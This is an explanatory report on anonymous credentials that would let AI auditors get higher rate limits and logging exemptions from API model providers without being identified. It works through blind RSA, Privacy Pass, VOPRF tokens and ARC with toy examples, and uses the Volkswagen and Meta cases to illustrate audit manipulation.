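# Anonymous credentials for auditors of AI models served over an API

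## Why auditors want special access and anonymity at once

An anonymous credential is cryptographic data that lets people prove they have a right to something without revealing who they are. Cryptographers first developed such credentials for electronic cash and other forms of private access. They might also serve auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) models, meaning outside people or bodies with authority to test a model, such as regulators, consulting firms or university groups. The public can use many of the most capable models only through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a text (the prompt) over the internet to the company that runs the model (the provider), whose servers return the model's answer. The customer never holds a copy of the model.

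Auditors sometimes need privileges that ordinary customers do not get. The two most important here are permission to send more requests than usual and an exemption from the provider's record-keeping. An auditor who asks for either one normally has to give a name, and from then on the provider knows which requests are tests and could answer them differently. A credential that proved the auditor's entitlement without revealing the name might solve some or all of this problem.

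### How a provider attributes and controls requests

A customer opens an account, registers a means of payment and creates an API key, a long secret string that works like a password for software. The customer's program sends the key with every request, in a header that accompanies the prompt. The provider's servers use the key to find the account, which determines who pays and what limits apply. The account usually represents an organisation rather than one person. OpenAI tells customers who belong to several organisations to check which one a request is using, since each can have its own billing arrangement and limits.

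A rate limit is a cap on how much a customer may send in a given period. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that the cap is meant to guard against deliberate flooding, share capacity fairly and keep the total load manageable. OpenAI counts both requests and units of text, by the minute and by the day, and the customer has to stop at whichever cap comes first. The caps generally rise as the organisation spends more. Anthropic also sets its limits by organisation, and *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate caps per minute for requests, input text and output text.

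Providers also keep logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain the prompt, the answer and labels from classifiers, which are programs that automatically mark text as, for instance, a likely breach of the rules. Enforcement then applies to the account. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company's enforcement team acts whenever an organisation's prompts reach certain rates of violation. An auditor who sends almost only forbidden prompts will reach such a rate much sooner than a customer who sends one by accident.

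### What auditors need that customers do not

An audit that compares a model's treatment of two groups of people, or counts how often the model gives a dangerous answer, needs many answers to distinguish a real difference from chance. The rate limit determines how long it takes to collect them. A wealthy auditor can get a high limit by spending money, but a research group with a small grant may not be able to. Even when traffic stays under the caps, OpenAI rejects it if it grows too quickly, and advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This makes it harder to start a large audit from nothing and finish it over a weekend.

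Suspension is a more serious obstacle for auditors who test safeguards. Much of this work is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave, often with prompts that the provider's usage policy forbids. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, which makes the claim hard to check from outside. In one public case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a visual plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Such suspensions brought no refunds, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues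 add, based on informal conversations in the field, that researchers may choose milder attacks for fear of the consequences. If that is common, the fear of a ban affects what audits find as well as who carries them out.

Auditors also have reason to hide their questions from the provider. If the provider has a copy of the test, its staff can correct the model on those questions alone, which improves the score without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer agrees. This rules out the most direct way of using the questions, but OpenAI still keeps a log that people at the company may read. With OpenAI's approval, some customers can have their prompts and answers left out of the abuse-monitoring logs for a particular organisation or project. OpenAI still holds these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow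 its policies.

### What researcher programmes and safe harbours offer

Providers' programmes for outside researchers mostly give money. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credits and reviews applications once a quarter. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine, issues the credits to the account and affiliation named in the application, and requires a separate request for a higher rate limit. Researchers remain bound by the usage policies and can appeal if they believe that OpenAI has suspended them in error. Anthropic's programme also normally gives $1,000 in credits and grants no exemption from its usage policy. However, if a researcher already works closely with an Anthropic employee, the employee can start an internal approval process for an exemption. If it succeeds, Anthropic will have the researcher's account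 "appropriately labeled".

That label protects the researcher from suspension, but it also marks every request from the account as research.

Longpre and colleagues wanted wider protection than such programmes give. They asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and the company would not be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to penalise these researchers' accounts. They acknowledge that the technical promise is difficult because a company must tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Their main solution was to let trusted third parties, such as universities and non-profit bodies, decide who gets access. Each partner would have its own API keys, authorise its own researchers and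 answer for any misuse. The company might not know who sent a prompt, but it could trace the prompt to the partner's key and would know that it came from a research channel.

HackerOne, which runs programmes in which firms reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, launched a version of the legal commitment in January 2026, a safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own systems and to waive, on a limited basis, any terms of service that would interfere with that research. The statement does not provide for anonymity. Adoption is voluntary, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own security research programmes.

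An auditor who cares more about anonymity than privileges can open an ordinary account without disclosing that they are an auditor. Their requests are then undeclared, which means they are intended to look like customer traffic, whereas declared requests are those the provider knows come from an auditor. However, an undeclared auditor has the same limits, logs and risk of suspension as an ordinary customer.

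### The danger of being recognised

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) defines audit manipulation as a platform changing its answers to a regulator to pass an audit, while leaving its answers to everyone else unchanged. The paper notes that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to notify platforms, which gives platforms the information they need to manipulate the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) also describes regulatory audits as "typically declared or easily detected". In one of its examples, a provider hides a small unfairness by changing two answers out of 400.

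In the best-known case of this kind, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the run. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device.

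A more recent case involves Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which runs a public Ad Library where anyone can search its advertisements by keyword. At the end of 2025 Reuters published an investigation based on internal Meta documents (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025, and more fully in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026). Meta had noticed that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a simple test of how well it dealt with fraudulent advertisements. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's users in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and on the last four days of the effort they found none. Meta later extended the method to other countries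 and built lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Reuters reported that Meta studied the searches of Japanese users in general and then guessed what regulators would type. The case is often described in stronger terms than this report supports, as when Godinot and colleagues write that Meta monitored the keywords used by Japanese regulators. Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, and the deleted scams could indeed no longer reach anyone. However, the internal documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A regulator who took the search results as a fair sample of all advertisements would have reached too favourable a conclusion, because Meta had cleaned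 that part of the collection more thoroughly than the rest.

These cases make it reasonable to worry that an AI provider would treat auditors differently from customers, though neither is evidence that one has. They show that large companies have tried to control what an inspector would see when a lot of money depended on the inspection. Research on recommendation systems offers somewhat closer evidence. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a collaboration between Meta and independent scientists on political polarisation, which was criticised because Facebook's algorithm behaved differently before the study than during it. Such a difference does not establish an intention to deceive, since companies change their systems all the time.

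It is easier to establish that AI providers could treat auditors differently than that they have a motive to. OpenAI runs a special access programme for selected life-science institutions, whose accounts receive more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. The company does this openly and for a sensible reason, but it means a provider can make a model's answers depend on who is asking. A provider that knew which accounts belonged to auditors could do the same during tests. It might also do so unintentionally. If it switched off an automatic filter to keep a red-teaming account from being blocked, the auditor would be testing a product that no ordinary customer uses.

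Volkswagen's software had to recognise each test as it happened, whereas Meta could predict the searches and clean up the results for everybody. Hiding the searcher's identity would therefore have made no difference in Meta's case. A provider could likewise prepare answers to a published set of audit questions, however well a credential hid the auditor. This gives auditors a reason to use new questions and to keep them out of the provider's logs.

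### Four requirements

A scheme that gave auditors privileges and anonymity together would have to meet four requirements.

1. Proof of entitlement: the party that checks a request can confirm that the sender has a right to the privilege. Without this, anyone who wanted to use the model unlogged could claim to be an auditor.
2. A limit on use: nobody can draw on the privilege without end. Every answer costs the provider computing time, and a credential that worked for ever would be worth stealing or selling.
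3. Unlinkability: nobody can connect a use of a credential to the moment when the auditor received it, or to another use.
4. Indistinguishability from customers: the provider cannot tell an auditor's request from an ordinary customer's.

The researcher programmes and safe harbours described above establish entitlement by name, account or a partner institution's key, and do not attempt this combination. Cryptographers have already built most of the necessary parts for other purposes, and a credential for auditors would largely combine them. A blind signature lets one party sign a message without seeing it. Privacy Pass is a protocol that lets visitors prove to a website that they have passed some check, without letting the site track them from visit to visit. Rate-limited credentials limit anonymous use, and group signatures let any member of a group sign on behalf of the whole. These tools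 address the first three requirements in different ways, but none of them meets the fourth by itself.

Suppose an issuer, the party whose secret key creates the credentials, gives 40 auditors credentials that each exempt one request from logging. If the cryptography works perfectly, the provider cannot tell which auditor sent a request or whether the same auditor sent the one before. The anonymity set, which is everyone who could have sent the request as far as the provider can tell, has 40 members, all of them auditors. The provider could therefore build a defeat device without identifying anyone, by answering with special care whenever a request carries one of these credentials. Enrolling a thousand auditors would not prevent this. Ordinary customers would have to use the same credentials for ordinary work, and even then the wording of a prompt or the network address behind it may reveal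 the auditor.

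## Blind signatures and single-use tokens

An ordinary digital signature could prove that an auditor is entitled to a privilege. The signer creates signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. An issuer could sign a statement that the holder is an approved auditor, and the provider could check that signature with each request. However, the issuer would know which statement it had given to whom, and the provider would see the same statement with every request from that auditor. If the two compared records, they could identify the auditor behind each request.

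The cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature in the early 1980s while working on electronic cash. It allows someone to obtain a signature on a message that the signer never sees. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signer signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the document inside. Anyone who later sees the document can tell that the signature is genuine, but not even the signer can tell which envelope it came from. In Chaum's scheme, a bank signed electronic coins this way. The bank knew how much each customer had withdrawn, but when a shop deposited a coin, the bank could not tell who had spent it.

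An issuer could grant permission for privileged requests in much the same way. The auditor picks a long random serial number and the issuer signs it blindly. The serial number and signature together form a token, a credential that works once.

### Blind RSA step by step

The most widely used blind signature relies on RSA, a signature method from the 1970s. The issuer multiplies two large prime numbers to get a number n, and publishes n together with an exponent e. It keeps a second exponent, d, secret. All calculations are "modulo n", which means only the remainder after division by n counts. The issuer chooses d so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. Finding d from the public values requires the prime factors of n, and nobody knows a practical way to find those with today's computers when n has several hundred digits.

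This example uses numbers small enough to check on a calculator. Let the primes be 61 and 53, so n = 3233, and let e = 17 and d = 2753. The auditor picks a serial number and puts it through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a number nobody can predict or control. Suppose the result, m, is 2790.

1. Blind. The auditor picks a secret random number r, called the blinding factor, and computes z = m × rᵉ mod n. With r = 2, the remainder of 2¹⁷ is 1752, and the remainder of 2790 × 1752 is 3017. The auditor sends 3017 to the issuer.
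2. Sign. The issuer computes zᵈ mod n, which here is 3017²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 130, and sends back 130.
3. Unblind. The auditor divides the reply by r. Dividing by 2 modulo 3233 means multiplying by 1617, because 2 × 1617 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is s = 65.
4. Verify. Anyone who knows the public key can compute sᵉ mod n. Here 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790, which matches the hash of the serial number, so the signature is valid.

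The method works because (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × rᵉᵈ = mᵈ × r. The issuer's secret exponent d turns the blinding factor rᵉ into r, which the auditor can divide out to get mᵈ. This is the same signature the issuer would have produced if it had signed 2790 openly.

The hash prevents forgery. Anyone can choose a signature first, say 10, and raise it to the power 17 to find the number it signs, which is 1096. But a forger also needs a serial number whose hash is 1096. In the toy example a few thousand guesses would probably find one, but with numbers of realistic size the search would never finish. The hash also stops people from multiplying two signatures together to get a third.

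*RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a version for practical use. It appeared as RFC 9474, one of the numbered documents in which engineers publish internet protocols. This version combines the hash with a standard form of padding. Any ordinary RSA software that supports this padding can check the finished signatures, so a provider would need no special software for that step. The RFC also cites a proof by the cryptographer Anna Lysyanskaya that, under certain assumptions about RSA and hash functions, a client who has obtained ten signatures cannot turn them into eleven. In an auditing scheme, the issuer therefore controls how many privileged requests exist, although it cannot see what it signs.

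### Why the issuer cannot match its records to tokens

Suppose a second auditor, B, has a serial number that hashes to 1096. B uses the blinding factor 3, sends the issuer 1726, receives 30 and unblinds it to 10. The issuer's records now show that auditor A sent 3017 and got 130, while auditor B sent 1726 and got 30. Later the provider passes the issuer two used tokens, (2790, 65) and (1096, 10), and asks which auditor each one came from.

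The issuer can try to test each pairing. If A's record led to a certain token, the blinding factor must have been the issuer's reply divided by the token's signature. The issuer can do this calculation for every record and every token, and it always gets an answer:

| Issuer's record | Blinding factor if the token was (2790, 65) | Blinding factor if the token was (1096, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A sent 3017, got 130 | 2 | 13 |
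| B sent 1726, got 30 | 1990 | 3 |

A used the blinding factor 2 and B used 3. But if A had held the other token and used 13, the issuer would have seen the same 3017. In general, if the issuer received z and returned y, then for any valid token (m, s) the blinding factor r = y/s would have produced z, because m × rᵉ = sᵉ × yᵉ/sᵉ = yᵉ = z. (The only exceptions are numbers that share a factor with n, which practically never occur when n is large.) Since auditors choose their blinding factors at random, with every value equally likely, the issuer has no reason in its records to prefer one pairing of auditors and tokens to another.

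No amount of computing power can reveal from an issuance log which auditor used which token, because the log does not contain that information. Denis and colleagues warn that a large quantum computer could break RSA by factoring the modulus n. Its owner could then forge tokens, but still could not link old tokens to auditors from the log. This matters for auditors because their requests may remain sensitive for years.

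The argument assumes that the auditor's software and the issuer's key are sound. If faulty software used the blinding factor 2 every time, the issuer could divide 130 by 2 and recognise the signature 65 when the auditor used it. A dishonest issuer could also publish a badly formed public key, so that raising a random number to the power e no longer makes every result equally likely. Denis and colleagues explain that such a key could help the issuer test guesses about a predictable message, and recommend adding 32 random bytes to the message before blinding it. A long random serial number gives the same protection.

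### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass uses signatures like these in a complete system for web traffic. Its original purpose was to help websites limit abuse from anonymity services such as Tor, which hides its users' network addresses. Visitors who passed a check could collect tokens and use them later. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, released three documents on Privacy Pass in June 2024. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024; RFC 9576) describes the roles and privacy goals. *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024; RFC 9577) defines how a website asks for a token and how a visitor presents one. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2024; RFC 9578) specifies how the issuer creates tokens.

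The system has four roles. The client, here the auditor's software, requests access. The attester checks that the client meets some condition, such as passing a test for human visitors or holding a valid account. For audits, the condition would be official approval. The issuer creates tokens for clients that the attester has approved. The verifier, which the documents call the origin, accepts tokens and decides what to allow in return. One organisation may play several roles.

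An exchange normally runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request, and the verifier replies with a challenge that names the issuer whose tokens it accepts.
2. The client passes the attester's check.
3. The client picks a random 32-byte serial number (the nonce), combines it with a hash of the challenge and an identifier for the issuer's public key, and blinds the result. The issuer signs it and the client unblinds the signature.
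4. The client repeats its request with the token attached, which the documents call redemption.
5. The verifier checks that the token is valid and that nobody has redeemed it before.

A client that already holds suitable tokens can redeem one without first contacting the issuer. The challenge determines whether clients can store tokens this way. If the verifier includes a fresh random value in the challenge, the client has to obtain a new token on the spot. The sender must then be one of the clients that contacted the issuer in those few seconds, and with only 40 auditors in the scheme, there might be only one. If the verifier leaves this value out, an auditor can collect tokens in March and spend them in June. Davidson and colleagues point out that this separation in time improves privacy.

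To prevent reuse, the verifier keeps a list of the tokens it has accepted and rejects any that appear again. It only needs to store each token's nonce, so a list covering a million requests takes about 32 megabytes. The nonce serves as what cryptographers call a nullifier, a value that reveals a second use without revealing the user. The verifier can clear the list once the tokens on it have expired. If several providers accepted the same tokens, they would need to share a list, or an auditor could use each token once with every provider.

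This check cannot stop people from giving their tokens away, because nothing in a token ties it to the client that requested it. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack" in which many clients collect tokens and pass them to one client, which then exceeds the limit meant for a single person. Auditors could likewise pool or sell their tokens. Capping the number of tokens per auditor limits the damage but does not prevent sharing.

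### Tokens that only the key holder can check

Blind RSA tokens are publicly verifiable, meaning anyone with the issuer's public key can check them. Celi and colleagues also specify a privately verifiable token, which only a holder of the issuer's secret key can check. It uses a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function (VOPRF).

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, and produces an output that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and input always give the same output. In an oblivious pseudorandom function, the issuer supplies the key and the client supplies a nonce as the input, and they compute the output together without either learning what the other supplied. The client receives the output, which serves as proof that the issuer took part.

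The blinding works much as it does in RSA, except that the blinding factor is now an exponent. The client hashes its input to an element h of a mathematical group and sends hʳ, where r is secret and random. The issuer raises this to its secret key k and returns hʳᵏ. The client knows r, so it can take the r-th root to get hᵏ. It then hashes hᵏ together with the input to produce the output. For example, in arithmetic modulo 23 with h = 3, r = 5 and k = 4, the client sends 3⁵ ≡ 13 and the issuer returns 13⁴ ≡ 18. Taking the fifth root here means raising to the power 9, which gives 18⁹ ≡ 12. This matches 3⁴ ≡ 12, so the client has obtained hᵏ without learning k or revealing h. The real protocol uses an elliptic curve, a different kind of group, in which recovering the key from such exchanges is infeasible.

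"Verifiable" refers to a proof, sent with the issuer's reply, that the issuer used the secret key matching its published public key. The proof reveals nothing else about the secret key. Without it, the issuer could use a different key for each client and later recognise clients by which key matched their tokens.

To check a VOPRF token, the verifier uses the issuer's key k to compute the function on the token's contents, then compares the result with the value the client presented. Anyone who has k can also create valid tokens, so an issuer that shared k with a provider would enable the provider to make its own. If the issuer didn't share k, it would have to check every token for the provider, and would see when auditors were active.

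Public verifiability makes little difference if the provider issues the tokens itself. VOPRF tokens are then attractive because they are smaller. The part that proves validity takes 48 bytes, compared with 256 for the blind RSA version. If an independent body issues the tokens, public verifiability is much more convenient. Celi and colleagues note that a verifier needs only the public key to accept publicly verifiable tokens, without the issuer's permission or cooperation. An auditing body could therefore publish one key and let any number of providers check its tokens.

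### One request from identity check to answer

Suppose a university group wants to test a model without leaving its questions in the provider's logs. A regulator acts as attester, an independent non-profit issues the tokens, and the provider has agreed to exempt one request from logging for each token it receives.

The group first shows the regulator who it is and what it plans to test. Its software then generates 500 nonces, blinds them and sends them to the issuer through the regulator. The regulator confirms to the issuer that they come from an approved auditor. The issuer signs all 500 and returns them through the regulator. Because the regulator relays the messages, the issuer doesn't need to see the group's name or network address. The software unblinds the signatures, checks each one against the issuer's public key and stores the tokens.

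Some weeks later the group sends the provider a prompt with one token attached. The provider checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is not on its list and adds it. It then turns off logging for this request, runs the model and sends back the answer.

| Party | What it learns | What the token hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator (attester) | The group's name and plans, and that it collected 500 tokens | The nonces, and when and for which prompts the group uses them |
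| Non-profit (issuer) | That an approved auditor asked for 500 signatures | The nonces, and which finished tokens came from this batch |
| Provider (verifier) | The prompt, the answer, the time, the sender's network address, and that the sender holds an auditor's token | Which auditor sent the request, and whether the same auditor sent any other |

The group can't send its API key, which would identify its account to the provider, so it needs another way to pay. The request is still a declared one, because the provider can see that the token belongs to an auditor.

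In principle, blinding prevents the three parties from connecting the token to the group even if they pool everything they know, but in practice they might use other information. If a named client collects a token at noon and an anonymous client redeems it a second later, the timing may be enough to link them. When one organisation plays all three roles, Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against any identity check that singles out a client. They also say that issuance and redemption should happen at different times, or that the client should reach the verifier through an anonymising service. The advice on identity checks is hard for audits to follow, because auditors nearly always have to give a name to be approved. This is one reason to have an attester outside the provider.

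Identity-checking companies have begun to offer such tokens. According to *Blind RSA*, a page in the documentation of one such company, Persona, the firm recognises a customer by its API key when it issues a token but cannot trace the finished signature back to that request. The page advises developers to use an established software library because mistakes in the blinding can destroy the privacy without any visible sign.

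### Visible fields and anonymous access to language models

Hendrickson and Wood (2026) note in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols with Public Metadata* that a basic token carries a single bit of information, namely whether it is valid. An auditing scheme would probably need more, such as an expiry date or a label showing whether the token grants a higher rate limit or an exemption from logging. The auditor should not be the one to write these details into the blinded message, because the issuer would sign them unseen and the auditor could claim any privilege.

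One solution is to use a separate key for each combination, such as one key to sign logging exemptions that expire in October and another for those that expire in November. Hendrickson and Wood explain that this becomes difficult as the number of keys grows, partly because the secure hardware that stores secret keys may be slow to create new ones and may add a fixed cost for each. Their draft, still a work in progress at the IETF, instead uses partially blind signatures and a corresponding version of the VOPRF. A partially blind signature hides the serial number but leaves one field that the client, the issuer and the verifier can all read. Changing that field afterwards makes the signature invalid.

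In the RSA version, the visible field determines the public exponent. In the earlier toy example, 17 could be the exponent for October and 7 the exponent for November. The issuer knows the factors of 3233, so it can compute the matching secret exponents, 2753 for October and 1783 for November. The token (2790, 65) passes the October check because 65¹⁷ leaves a remainder of 2790 when divided by 3233. If an auditor relabels it as a November token, the verifier computes 65⁷, gets a remainder of 1317 and rejects it. The real scheme derives the exponent from the text of the field, so one key works for any number of dates and labels.

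In *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services*, Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) propose using partially blind signatures to give ordinary customers anonymous access to large language models. The provider both issues and verifies the signatures. Customers log in and pay under their own names, collect signed tickets, log out and use the tickets anonymously. The proposal covers the two common ways of selling such a service.

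In the per-request mode, a customer buys a fixed number of requests, N. The customer's software generates N random tickets and blinds them, and the provider signs them together with a visible field containing the model type and maximum request length. Each request uses up one ticket, and the provider keeps a list of used signatures. Providers normally charge by the amount of text, but a running balance would give every customer a recognisable number. Mao and colleagues avoid this by charging the same for every request up to the maximum length. Someone who asks a one-line question therefore pays as much as someone who submits a long document, and an audit may consist mostly of one-line questions.

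The subscription mode allows unlimited requests until a deadline. An individual deadline would identify the customer, so all monthly subscriptions end on the same day, for instance the first of the next month. The customer starts with one signed ticket. Each request includes the current ticket and a new, blinded one, which the provider signs and returns with the model's answer. The customer then unblinds the new ticket and uses it for the next request. The provider saw only the blinded version when signing, so it cannot recognise the ticket when the customer uses it.

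Mao and colleagues say that a provider in this mode need not keep a list of used tickets, because a copied ticket gives nobody access beyond the deadline, but they acknowledge that without the list several people could use one subscription at the same time. This matters more for auditors than for ordinary subscribers, since a leaked ticket would let strangers use the model unlogged for the rest of the month. Keeping the list prevents this, but if the connection fails after the provider has recorded the old ticket and before the new one arrives, the auditor has no valid ticket and needs some way to recover. The auditor also has to wait for each answer before sending the next prompt, which makes a large audit slow.

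The proposal precisely defines what the signature hides through a game. A dishonest signer chooses two messages. Two honest users each obtain a signature on one of them, and a coin toss decides who gets which. The signer then sees both finished signatures and guesses the result of the toss. The scheme counts as unlinkable if no feasible strategy is right noticeably more than half the time. If the visible fields of the two users differ, the signer does not see the signatures, because the fields would reveal the answer. The guarantee therefore covers only people whose tickets carry the same visible field. If 40 auditors were spread evenly over two privileges and four expiry dates, each would be hidden in a group of only five.

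Mao and colleagues tested their design with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that the signatures added little delay. They intended the design for all customers, so an auditor could use the same tickets as everyone else, but a visible "exempt from logging" field would identify the sender as an auditor.

### The limits of single-use tokens

Each token must be blinded, processed with the issuer's secret key and unblinded separately. An audit of 100,000 prompts therefore needs 100,000 signatures, and tests of models that carry out long tasks may use hundreds of requests per task. With blind RSA, the messages for 100,000 tokens come to only about 50 megabytes. The issuer's work, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens, is a greater concern. The basic Privacy Pass protocols also issue only one token at a time. IETF's *Batched Tokens* (2024), a draft extension, lets an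 issuer create several VOPRF tokens at once and cover them all with a single proof. This reduces the work per token, but the issuer still has to process each one.

Single-use tokens are also hard to cancel. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 logging exemptions and the issuer then learns that the auditor is selling them. The issuer can refuse to give this auditor any more, but it cannot tell the provider which tokens to reject, because it has never seen their serial numbers. An honest auditor whose tokens have been stolen can hand over a copy of the serial numbers for the provider to add to its list of used tokens, but an auditor who is selling tokens will not do this.

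To cancel one auditor's tokens, the issuer has to withdraw the key that signed them, which also cancels every other auditor's tokens signed with that key. Davidson and colleagues describe the same problem for an attester whose checks have failed, because a verifier that cannot tell its tokens from those of other attesters may have to reject them all. Short expiry dates reduce the damage by limiting how long stolen or sold tokens work. However, auditors then have to collect new tokens more often, and fewer of them hold tokens from the same period, which makes each auditor easier to identify.

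## Limiting and billing many anonymous requests

The issuer creates a multi-use credential once, and the auditor's software derives many uses from it, so the issuer doesn't have to do a separate calculation for every request. Each use must look unrelated to the others, but the provider still has to detect when someone exceeds the limit. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) allow a fixed number of uses, which can happen at the same time. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a balance that the provider reduces without seeing it. With rate-limit nullifiers, anyone who exceeds the limit reveals their own secret key.

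### Proofs about hidden numbers

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that ARC and ACT use the same two tools. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, and its engineers have helped write specifications for both designs.

The first tool is an algebraic message authentication code (MAC). An ordinary MAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and only someone with the same key can create or check it. An algebraic MAC uses operations in a mathematical group, like the exponentiation in the VOPRF tokens described earlier, so the holder can disguise the code with random numbers and still prove that it is valid.

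The second tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Take the earlier toy group, arithmetic modulo 23 with h = 3. An auditor has the secret k = 4 and has published 3⁴ ≡ 12. To prove knowledge of k:

1. The auditor picks a random number, say 7, and sends 3⁷ ≡ 2.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 5.
3. The auditor computes 7 + 5 × 4 = 27 and sends 5, since powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps in this group.
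4. The verifier checks that 3⁵ equals 2 × 12⁵. Both leave a remainder of 13.

Someone who does not know k can prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but with numbers of realistic size the verifier will almost never pick that challenge. The answer does not reveal k, because the random number 7 masks it. In practice, the auditor's software computes the challenge by hashing the earlier messages, so the whole proof fits into one message.

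Proofs of this kind can also show that several hidden numbers satisfy an equation. It is harder to prove that a hidden number is not negative, because exponents wrap around. In the toy group, someone with 3 credits who spends 5 ends up with 9. A range proof prevents this. The user writes the hidden number in binary and puts each digit in a commitment, which hides a value but stops the user from changing it later. The user then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the hidden number. For a balance of 12, which is 1100 in binary, the user proves that 8 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0 equals the balance. With ten binary digits, the balance must lie between 0 and 1,023. In a group of realistic size, an overdrawn balance would wrap around to a number with 76 decimal digits, which is too large to write in ten binary digits.

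### ARC: many uses in parallel

Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, defines ARC as a credential that a client can present up to a fixed number of times, N, with each presentation unlinkable to the others and to the credential's creation. It works as follows:

1. The auditor's software picks a secret k and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer returns a MAC on it. This one exchange covers all N uses.
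2. For each request, the software picks a use number i between 0 and N − 1 that it has not yet used with this provider. (The specification calls it a nonce, but it is a small number, unlike the random nonce in a Privacy Pass token.)
3. The software hashes a description of the context, such as the provider's name and the month, to a group element H. It then computes a tag, which is the (k + i)-th root of H.
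4. The software disguises the MAC and proves in zero knowledge that the tag comes from a secret the issuer has authenticated.
5. The provider checks the proof, confirms that the tag is not on its list of used tags and adds it.

Suppose k = 4, N = 3 and H = 3 in the toy group. The auditor's three tags are 4, 18 and 9, because 4⁴, 18⁵ and 9⁶ all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. A fourth request would have to repeat a use number and therefore a tag, which the provider would reject. The tags act as nullifiers, and nobody can link them unless they know k or can calculate it.

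If a second provider's context hashes to 9, the same credential produces the tags 16, 2 and 12. An auditor could therefore send N requests to each of several providers, and the providers could not link the requests by comparing their lists of tags. Cloudflare calls this late origin-binding. A blind-signature token lacks this feature because two providers that received the same token would see the same serial number. However, only providers with the issuer's secret key could check the ARC credential.

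A provider that sees the use number may learn how many requests the auditor has already sent. If the auditor's software counts up from zero, a request numbered 837 must come from someone who has already sent 837 others in that context. The software can avoid this by using the numbers in random order, or it can hide the number and add a range proof that it is below N. According to Trouton's *IETF 123 privacy pass notes* (2025), the Privacy Pass working group discussed both options in July 2025. A September message in the IETF's *Call for adoption* (2025) thread noted that the proof for hidden use numbers was unfinished and would affect how much work checking takes.

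### Why the IETF stopped work on ARC

The working group adopted ARC's issuance protocol in February 2026 and abandoned it on 22 July. According to the official record of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), this was because the group could not develop "an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability". It decided to concentrate on alternatives that offer this property. The draft expired on 3 September.

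Patton (2026) explained the weakness in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, a presentation to the working group in May. A large quantum computer could compute which root of H a tag is. In the toy example, this would show that the tags 4, 18 and 9 are the fourth, fifth and sixth roots of 3. The real k is an enormous random number, so two different credentials would practically never give roots so close together. The three requests must therefore come from the same credential. A provider could store tags today and connect them once such a computer exists, which Patton thought might be as early as 2029. Blind RSA tokens do not have this problem.

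Patton also presented a repair, crediting it to Michael Rosenberg and Michele Orrù. During issuance, the user commits to a random polynomial of degree N, a formula with N + 1 secret coefficients, and later uses its values as tags. Up to N values reveal no pattern, even to someone with unlimited computing power. However, the work grows in proportion to N, rather than to the logarithm of N as in ordinary ARC, so Patton considered the repair unsuitable for high limits. The limit would also apply to all providers together, not to each one separately.

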